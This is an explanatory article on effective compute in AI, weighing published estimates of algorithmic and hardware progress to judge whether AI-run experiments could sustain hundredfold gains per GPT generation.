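# Whether AI-run experiments can sustain hundredfold gains in effective compute per model generation

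## What effective compute is and what a hundredfold gain per generation means

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence that combines the amount of computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. Developers can improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by using more computation or by finding algorithms and data that get more ability from the same amount. Effective compute puts both kinds of improvement on one scale, so that researchers can compare models from different years and forecast how fast later ones will improve.

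Staff at OpenAI have described each numbered generation of their models as a hundredfold step. AI systems can now do part of the experimental work that finds better training methods. Whether they could sustain steps of that size depends heavily on what grows a hundredfold.

### Basic terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a computer performs to train one model. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives about 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 10^25 as a plausible figure for GPT-4. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from large bodies of text. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour and reasoning, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

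The usual count covers only the final training run and leaves out experiment compute, which a laboratory uses to test ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while GPT-5's whole development, experiments included, likely took more. It is also unclear whether the compute behind a large model should count towards a smaller one when the large model writes training data for it.

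In another essay, Epoch AI explains the efficiency half of the measure with a graph. Take one training method and plot the capability of the resulting models against their training compute. A better method reaches each level of capability with less compute, so the curve shifts to the left. The size of that shift, as a factor, is the compute efficiency gain, and it leads directly to the definition:

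effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and takes that year as its reference date, so the efficiency gain for 2024 is 1 by definition. Two years later, its methods need only a fifth of the compute to reach the same capability, and it trains a new model with 10^26 FLOP. Training compute has grown tenfold and the efficiency gain is 5, so the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times that of the old one. A developer using 2024 methods would have needed that much compute to match the new model, so the figure depends on the reference date.

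Growth in the efficiency gain over time is called algorithmic progress. The term is slightly misleading because it also covers gains from better data, which Epoch AI suspects make up most of the total. Some writers prefer the term "software progress."

### Comparing two real models

The graph is accurate only if a better method moves the whole curve sideways by one fixed factor. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger share of compute in a big training run than in a small one. Their efficiency gain has no single value, so anyone reporting it has to state the point on the curve at which it is measured.

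*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a survey published in August 2025 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the growth in effective compute between an earlier, weaker model and a later, stronger one. It is the factor by which a team would have had to increase its compute to match the later model if it had only the algorithms of the earlier model's day and about three months to adapt them to the larger computing budget. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

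The three-month allowance matters because a training recipe rarely works unchanged at a much larger size. Without it, routine retuning would be counted as algorithmic progress. The definition also sets the comparison at the later model's capability, whereas many estimates take a level that an old model reached and track how little compute newer methods need to reach it. METR's approach will give the larger number where gains grow with scale.

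Nobody can observe METR's quantity directly, since no laboratory would pay to run obsolete methods at today's scale. "Matching" the stronger model is also hard to define. Earlier research often used perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't capture what post-training adds. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value. That is sensible for a forecasting question, but it relies a good deal on judgement.

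Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from an AI safety group that describes its own reasoning as speculative, estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ability by about one standard deviation of human performance, with large error bars. Its main evidence comes from exams that people also take. GPT-4, with roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored higher by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores on the law school admission test and by 0.5 on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT. On the essay's estimate, a hundredfold gain would lift a model from the middle of a profession to about its 98th percentile.

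### Two readings of the hundredfold figure

"A hundredfold gain per generation" can mean that effective compute grows a hundredfold through a combination of more computing power and better methods, or that efficiency alone grows a hundredfold. If training compute and efficiency each grow tenfold, effective compute grows a hundredfold. That satisfies the first meaning, but the efficiency gain is only a tenth of what the second requires. If efficiency grows a hundredfold and training compute grows tenfold, effective compute grows a thousandfold.

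AI-run experiments would face a very different task in each case. A developer could in principle reach the whole-product figure just by buying more chips, so better methods need only supply the part of the gain that hardware growth does not.

The people who have used the figure mostly meant something simpler than either reading, apparently just computing power. The clearest statement from inside OpenAI comes from a recorded discussion of how the company trained GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an unnamed participant as saying that the team used the convention of "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". The quoted sentence does not specify what increases, but elsewhere in the discussion Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, talks about scaling to more compute to get "another 10x jump", which suggests that the convention refers to computing power.

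Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who tried the model before its release, as saying that it had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. A tenfold increase over half a version number implies a hundredfold increase over a whole one, so his remark fits the convention, though it covers only raw compute. OpenAI published no figure, but the Interconnects newsletter essay *GPT-4.5* also arrived at tenfold by guessing that the model had five times the parameters (its adjustable numbers) and twice the data. Karpathy found the result underwhelming, with everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to.

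Epoch AI also says that OpenAI historically scaled training compute by around 100x with each whole-numbered GPT. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 quoted above differ by exactly that factor. None of these statements attributes a hundredfold gain to better algorithms. The algorithms-only reading is therefore a much stronger claim than the convention supports, and even the whole-product reading applies a rule about raw compute to effective compute.

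Raw and effective compute had risen together in earlier models, but GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training techniques for reasoning, which let OpenAI cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million.

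The less training compute grows, the more of a hundredfold gain in effective compute must come from better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. If GPT-5 had followed that trend from GPT-4, its training compute would have risen nearly fiftyfold, and a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency would have been enough to reach a hundredfold total. But most leading models of the period used less than three times the compute of GPT-4. If GPT-5 used three times as much, a hundredfold total required a 33-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

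### A generation is a name

The annual rate implied by a hundredfold gain per generation depends on how long a generation lasts, and the time between OpenAI's numbered models has varied. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If a generation lasts m months, a 100x gain requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 100^(12/m) each year.

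| Step | Months between releases | Annual growth needed for a 100x gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33 | about 5x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | about 7x |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 13 | about 70x |

Three successive hundredfold gains over the full 75 months would need growth of about 9x a year. The last step alone would need a far higher rate, most likely because OpenAI moved to a new version number before the technology had advanced by a full generation. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI built the model on its largest training run yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), and that its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". Neither statement gives a number of operations, so neither shows a hundredfold gain over GPT-5.

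Names also depend on commercial choices. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably an attempt at a model called GPT-5. If OpenAI had used that name, the second step would have lasted 23 months, and the rate needed for a hundredfold gain would have been about 11x a year instead of 7x, with no change in the technology. Astral Codex Ten warned that its own projections would not apply if OpenAI gave the name GPT-6 to a model less than a full generation ahead.

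It is safer to start from an annual growth rate and work out how long a hundredfold gain takes. If a quantity grows by a factor a each year, then after T years it has grown by a^T. Setting this equal to 100 and solving gives

T = ln 100 / ln a

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual growth factor (a) | Years for a 100x gain (T) |
|---|---|
| 1.6x | 9.8 |
| 2.2x | 5.8 |
| 3x | 4.2 |
| 6x | 2.6 |
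| 10x | 2.0 |
| 20x | 1.5 |

The formula works for either reading, as long as the growth rate and the hundredfold gain refer to the same quantity. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress alone is about 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, a hundredfold efficiency gain would take two years, but at 2x it would take nearly seven. Redwood Research estimates that the whole product grows around 15x a year, which would give a hundredfold gain in about 20 months.

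Because growth compounds, doubling a large annual growth factor saves less time than doubling a small one. Moving from 10x to 20x a year brings a hundredfold gain only six months sooner, while moving from 1.6x to 3.2x brings it almost six years sooner. The 70x a year in the earlier table is the rate at which the whole product would grow a hundredfold in 13 months. To reach it, progress would have to run about 1.6 times as fast as Redwood Research's 15x a year, which is a large acceleration but much smaller than comparing 70 with 15 suggests.

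### Why AI-run experiments might change the rate

Better training methods come mostly from trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way to filter training data, writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, compares the results and decides whether the idea deserves a larger test. In AI-run experimentation, AI agents do all of this with little human direction. An agent is a model that can use a computer and work through a long task by itself.

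Automating the thinking, coding and analysis in this cycle would let a laboratory expand its research labour without hiring, by running many copies of an agent at once, day and night. If the methods they found made the next agents cheaper or more capable, those agents would find further improvements sooner. Researchers call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which better software accelerates AI progress while the amount of hardware stays roughly fixed. Redwood Research's median guess is that software could bring a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after full automation of AI research, equivalent to three generations of hundredfold gains.

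That guess assumes agents that can replace nearly the whole research staff of an AI company, and it may underestimate how much compute experiments need. More labour does not itself supply the chips to test ideas, and improvements that depend on scale may show their value only in large runs. The participants in METR's survey were more cautious. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups thought that post-training was the most likely source of such an acceleration and that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. When asked to assume that AI systems outperformed human researchers at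 month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the specialists' median barely changed.

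## How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

No laboratory publishes a running measure of its compute efficiency gain, so researchers infer the growth rate from released models. They need each model's release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its capability, and good figures for all three are scarce. Recent central estimates range from about 2.5x to 60x a year. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would take five years at the low end and little more than one at the high end.

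### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method tracks how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability changes over time. An analyst chooses a test score, finds the models that reach it, and notes each one that used less training compute than any before it. A line through those record-setters gives the annual rate. If the record was 10^24 FLOP at first and 10^23 FLOP two years later, the requirement fell tenfold, or about 3.2x a year. This fixed-level method needs very little theory, but only the record-setters affect the slope, and there are often just a handful of them.

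The statistical method fits an equation to all the models at once, with capability depending on both training compute and date. The analyst then uses the equation to calculate how much extra compute would have improved a model as much as a year of better methods did. This estimate draws on more models, but its accuracy depends on how well the equation fits.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the statistical method to text prediction. They took a standard scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text in its training, and added the passage of time:

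L = E + A / (N · e^(pt))^α + B / (D · e^(qt))^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N, the number of parameters, is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the term with D, the amount of training data, is the extra error from limited data. A and B set how large these two errors are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

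The augmented scaling law accounts for algorithmic progress by multiplying the parameter count N by e^(pt) and the amount of training data D by e^(qt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. If p is positive, a model of fixed size performs better each year, as though it had more parameters. The rate q does the same for data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q when N and D are fixed, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. This is a gain of about 2.8x a year.

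### The estimates up to 2024

The first long record came from image classification, where researchers used the same benchmark, ImageNet, for many years. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented open-source models released after AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, to see how much compute each needed to match its performance. As Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues recount, the requirement fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, or about 4x a year. The rate clearly varied with the task and the dates, even in work with unusually solid compute figures.

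Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the statistical method to ImageNet and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That corresponds to efficiency growing 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.4x to 8x.

Language models were harder to study because few benchmarks had stayed in use. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 models scored on passages from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They tried about 90 versions of their equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from the data. With that version, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95%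 interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to efficiency growing 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

The estimate became much less certain when the paper appeared at a conference later that year. In that version, Ho and colleagues still give a halving time of about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, equivalent to gains of about 64x to 1.5x a year. They say in the full text that they are sceptical of the very fast end. The central figure also depends on the equation used. The preferred equation now gives 6.1 months, and pooling the different equations gives 7.5. People who quote the result as "3x a year" usually leave out these uncertainties.

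The long-run gain is also an extrapolation. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods would have improved performance as much as using 22,000 times more compute, but the dataset contains no direct example of a gain even half that size. This isn't surprising, because nobody trained an enormous model with 2014 methods. Some improvements also yield different gains depending on how much compute is used, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured gain may therefore come from growing compute budgets.

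Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the rate of progress before and after various dates to see whether it had changed. They found a pronounced speed-up only when they split the data at the start of 2017. Splits at other years showed slightly faster progress afterwards, but the test was too weak to detect a modest change.

### Estimates from newer models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data end in 2023, and loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of the effects of post-training. Newer studies use benchmarks of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Models tend to reach the maximum score on these within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long enough period.

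*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability rises above difficulty. Fitting these estimates to 1,324 actual scores lets analysts compare models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same approach.

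To turn capability into a rate of algorithmic progress, they wrote

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing anything else. The remainder, b, measures the quality of the algorithms and data.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained the small and large models in each family with the same methods, so differences in capability within a family should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b was calculated for every model, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given C therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

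The estimate is weakest in its value for k, which comes from just twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. A lower slope raises the estimated rate both because less of the observed improvement is attributed to compute, which leaves more for b, and because each unit of b then corresponds to a larger saving. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the overall range at 1x to 50x and say they are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, though they found no strong reason to exclude it.

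Another method, which followed the models with the best algorithmic quality instead of the most capable ones, gave 9x a year. Epoch AI lists two further results from the same study. An ordinary regression gave 20x, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x, and the fixed-level method gave a central figure of 10x, with estimates for individual levels ranging from 2x to 400x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. Its author, Aaron Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He applied the fixed-level method to models from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. He drew a separate line for every five points on the index. The median slope was 16x a year,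 and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

The individual slopes range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year. Scher checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about 40x a year. When he removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which critics thought had inflated the result, the weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. His overall guess for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

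Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a much lower figure using METR's "time horizon", a measure closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill and colleagues reasoned that growth in the time horizon must come from growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and that a given percentage increase in either has the same effect. They therefore estimated the growth in algorithmic efficiency by subtracting the growth in training compute from the total growth in effective compute.

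Suppose, in round numbers, that the time horizon doubles every seven months and training compute grows 4.5x a year. The time horizon's continuous growth rate is then 1.19 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.454%, so effective compute must be growing at 1.19 / 0.454 = 2.62 a year. Training compute accounts for ln 4.5 = 1.50 of that. The remaining 1.12 comes from algorithmic progress, equivalent to about 3x a year.

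Their own calculation, on the models with known compute in METR's data, gave 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9x to 37x. Its advantage over the 2024 study is that it counts gains from post-training. But the 0.454 comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and small changes to it shift the estimate considerably. In the round-number example, 0.50 would give 2.4x a year and 0.40 would give 4.3x.

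The falling price of using AI models is a partial check on estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about 3x a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 3.22x, with a 90% interval from 1.54x to 6.75x. These figures measure the cost of running a model, and training compute may behave differently. For example, a developer can use extra compute to train a small model that is cheap to run, which lowers prices without saving any training compute.

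The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is Tadepalli's own. He gave half the weight to the GPQA price result and divided the rest equally among the 2024 language-model study, the 2022 ImageNet study and a measure of the gains that do not depend on scale. The average is about 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. His sources suit his aim of estimating how quickly AI labour becomes cheaper to run, but they leave out both high estimates from December 2025. They also include one figure far below the others, about 1.09x a year for the gains that do not depend on scale. Without it, the same weighting would give nearly 3x.

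### Why the estimates disagree

Policy documents also give different ranges. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2x to 6x a year, which matches the narrower interval in the first version of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' paper. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives the range of published estimates as 3x to 60x.

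Part of the trouble is missing data. Leading companies often do not disclose how much compute they use, so analysts must leave out important models or use rough estimates. The fixed-level method is especially sensitive to errors because it selects the models that appear to have used the least compute, which can include models whose compute was underestimated. Early runs of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200x a year, largely because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

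The fixed-level method can also go wrong when it compares models from different laboratories. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. OpenAI probably already had more efficient methods than xAI, so the time between the two releases is almost no guide to how quickly anyone's methods improved.

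The statistical method can fail for the same reason, though less visibly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' equation assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a laboratory knows how good its own methods are when it decides how large a model to train. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' gains to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If they use less data because they can beat their rivals without it, extra data appears to help little, and the estimate is too high.

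Whitfill tested the argument on simulated data with a true efficiency gain of 45% a year. The statistical method estimated a gain of only 16.5% when efficient laboratories tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use less (−0.5). He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate of progress is too high. It is calculated from the augmented scaling law by dividing the rate at which loss falls with the date by the rate at which it falls with more data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit put the exponent for data, β, at around 0.04, but experiments that varied the amount of data while holding the algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. If the experiments are right, the fitted β is about nine times too small, which would make the estimated growth rate about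 nine times too high.

Applying that ninefold correction to the whole estimate would cut the continuous growth rate from 1.10 (3x a year) to 0.12 (1.13x a year). A hundredfold gain would then take almost forty years. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. A rate of 1.13x a year is also hard to reconcile with Hernandez and Brown's results, since they ran their own models and still found 1.7x in one case and about 4x in another. The full correction is probably too large, but the objection is a good reason to distrust the narrow interval in the first version of the 2024 paper.

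Ho, Denain and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating k within families of models that share the same methods, but all their results then depend on whether compute affects Meta's models in the same way as other developers' models.

### Post-training, distillation and benchmarks

None of the estimates accounts for post-training well. The 2024 study excludes it by design, so its rate is too low as a measure of all algorithmic progress. Newer studies use benchmark scores that include the benefits of post-training, but developers seldom publish how much compute it takes, and analysts who miss some of that compute will overestimate the rate. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining in the great majority of the models he studied, so the error may be small for them, but he names Grok 4 as an exception.

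Epoch AI lists only one annual figure for post-training, an informal estimate of 3x a year by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. If pretraining and post-training each improved 3x a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9x. That is close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year, but the agreement is weak evidence because Anthropic gave no reasoning for its estimate.

Reasoning models complicate this further because they use more compute each time someone runs them, and Scher scored them at their highest reasoning setting. Some of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore a shift of compute from training to use.

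Analysts must also choose whether to include distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. A distilled model can appear to need very little training compute if the analyst ignores the compute used to train the larger model. In their main estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they knew were distilled. Scher kept them, arguing that developers will naturally use existing models to train later ones. Either choice is reasonable, depending on the question the analyst wants to answer.

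Scher measured catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to repeat what a model has already done falls. A laboratory trying to build the most capable model yet depends on frontier progress, the rate at which better methods raise the highest capability it can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress could be faster because the follower knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can often learn directly from the leader's model through distillation. But frontier progress could be faster if adding compute to old methods brings rapidly diminishing returns at high levels of capability. Scher's 16x to 60x is therefore poor evidence of how fast a leading laboratory advances, and could be too high or too low.

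Benchmarks probably bias most of the newer estimates upwards. Developers train their models to do well on well-known tests, and questions from older tests can end up in training data. The Intelligence Index also includes tasks that require software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023, so it may underrate older models. Epoch AI says targeted training makes it only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because newer models also improve at other tasks.

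Comparing two of OpenAI's own models avoids some of these difficulties. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, 62 months after GPT-3, used about the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI estimated how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, based on how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. It then used the time between the two releases to convert that estimate into an annual rate.

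If the older methods would have needed a hundred times GPT-3's compute, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then efficiency grew by a factor of 100^(12/62), or 2.4x, a year. If they would have needed a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the rate is 3.8x. Epoch AI gives a range of 2x to 5x a year, which compounds to a total saving of about 36x to 4,100x over the 62 months.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b come from the same company, which reduces the effect of differences between laboratories but does not eliminate it, since the models are five years apart. The models that define the relationship also span several years, and the later ones already benefited from better methods, so the older methods alone would probably have needed even more compute than the relationship implies. Two other factors could make the gain look larger than it is. gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers, and its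 developers had years to prepare for a test that did not exist when GPT-3 was trained. One pair of models and one test cannot settle the rate, but the result makes it hard to believe that efficiency has barely improved.

### Which estimates support a hundredfold gain in two to three years

Algorithmic efficiency must grow 10x a year to improve a hundredfold in two years, or about 4.6x a year to do so in three. The table shows how long a hundredfold gain would take at each central estimate. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are 80% intervals and others 90% or 95%, and the LLaMA-based range is a spread across model families.

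| Estimate | What it measures | Annual gain | Range | Years for 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four earlier measures | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pretraining only | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x | 4.4 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of running open-weight models | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x | 3.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks that models complete | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x | 3.6 |
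| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, LLaMA-based slope | 6x | 1x to 50x | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x | 2.0 |
| MIRI | Overall guess for catch-up progress | 20x | 2x to 200x | 1.5 |

The main estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supports a hundredfold gain within three years, and its 9x, 10x and 20x alternatives would shorten that to about two years or less, in line with Epoch AI's best guess. Scher's catch-up rates are more than fast enough, but they describe how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute. The 2024 language-model study, the time-horizon estimate, the price data, Tadepalli's average and most of the range from the gpt-oss-20b comparison all fall short of the 4.6x a year needed for a hundredfold gain in three years.

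A hundredfold gain in three years requires about 4.6x a year. Every range in the table includes that rate, so none of these studies rules out or establishes such a gain. It is plausible if the benchmark-based estimates are roughly right about frontier models. A hundredfold gain in two years requires 10x a year, which has much weaker support from Epoch AI's informal guess, the less reliable variants of the benchmark study, and catch-up rates that may not apply at the frontier.

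## How algorithmic gains compare with growth in hardware

Training compute has grown about 5x a year, which is faster than algorithmic efficiency on four of the seven central estimates above. Most of that growth comes from developers spending more money, and only a small part comes from better chips. Spending could slow for reasons unrelated to research.

### Faster chips, more chips and more money

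The compute in a training run is the product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × average fraction of top speed × length of the run

For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second will perform about 3 × 10^26 operations if they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days.

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. It attributes this growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips, but gives no separate rates for the number of chips and the length of runs.

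Growth in training compute can be split more clearly into growth in spending and growth in the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x, close to the observed 5x. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better-value chips for one quarter. The figures cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck, but spending would still account for most of the growth if either figure were somewhat off.

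The usual yardstick for hardware is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

| Quantity | Annual growth | Doubling time | Years for 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.41x | 24 months | 13.3 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 21 months | 11.5 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x | 9 months | 5.0 |
| Cost of training | 3.5x | 7 months | 3.7 |
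| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 5 months | 2.9 |

Better chips alone would therefore take more than a decade to deliver a hundredfold gain at constant spending. Even the lowest central estimate of algorithmic progress, 2.5x a year, is much faster than Moore's law.

Training compute has also grown twice as fast as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The largest runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while if developers give them a bigger share of the world's chips or let them run longer, but the share cannot double every year for long. Cost is also a constraint, because a training run whose cost grows 3.5x a year is 43 times as expensive after three years. The 5x trend can therefore continue far into the future only if chip production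 grows faster.

### Dividing past progress between scale and algorithms

In their 2024 study of text prediction, Ho and colleagues compared the contributions of better algorithms and greater training compute in two ways. The simpler way was to multiply the two gains. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms brought an estimated 22,000-fold gain and training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

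The two factors multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. The million-fold growth in compute is six factors of ten and the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain is about 4.3, so compute supplied 58% of the growth. The million-fold figure is rounded up generously. It is based on compute doubling roughly every six months, which over nine years gives about 260,000x and would put compute's share at 56%.

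The second method used the fitted equation to predict how much perplexity would fall as four factors moved from an old model's values to a new one's. The factors were the number of parameters, the amount of data, and how efficiently models used each. The effect of changing one factor depends on which others have already changed, so the method averaged its effect over every possible order of changes. This average is the factor's Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

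By this measure, scale (more parameters and data) contributed more than algorithms. It accounts for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, an older kind of language model, to GPT-3, and 93% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Across all the pairs of models compared, scale's share was roughly 60% to 95%, leaving 5% to 40% for algorithms.

Algorithms accounted for a smaller share of the gains in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic innovation after the transformer arrived. They think the share more likely fell because developers began to increase their computing budgets much faster around 2018 and 2019.

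The percentages are only a rough split between scale and algorithms. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI acknowledges that the two effects are hard to separate because developers scaled up their models and improved their methods at the same time. Some of the gains attributed to scale may also be due to algorithms, since the transformer may have made it worthwhile to use so much compute in the first place. The study also leaves out post-training, which became much more important after the period its data cover.

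### Kaplan's case for algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much more of the growth in capabilities to algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which compares ways for AI companies to limit how fast they advance. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated this growth over the past few years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

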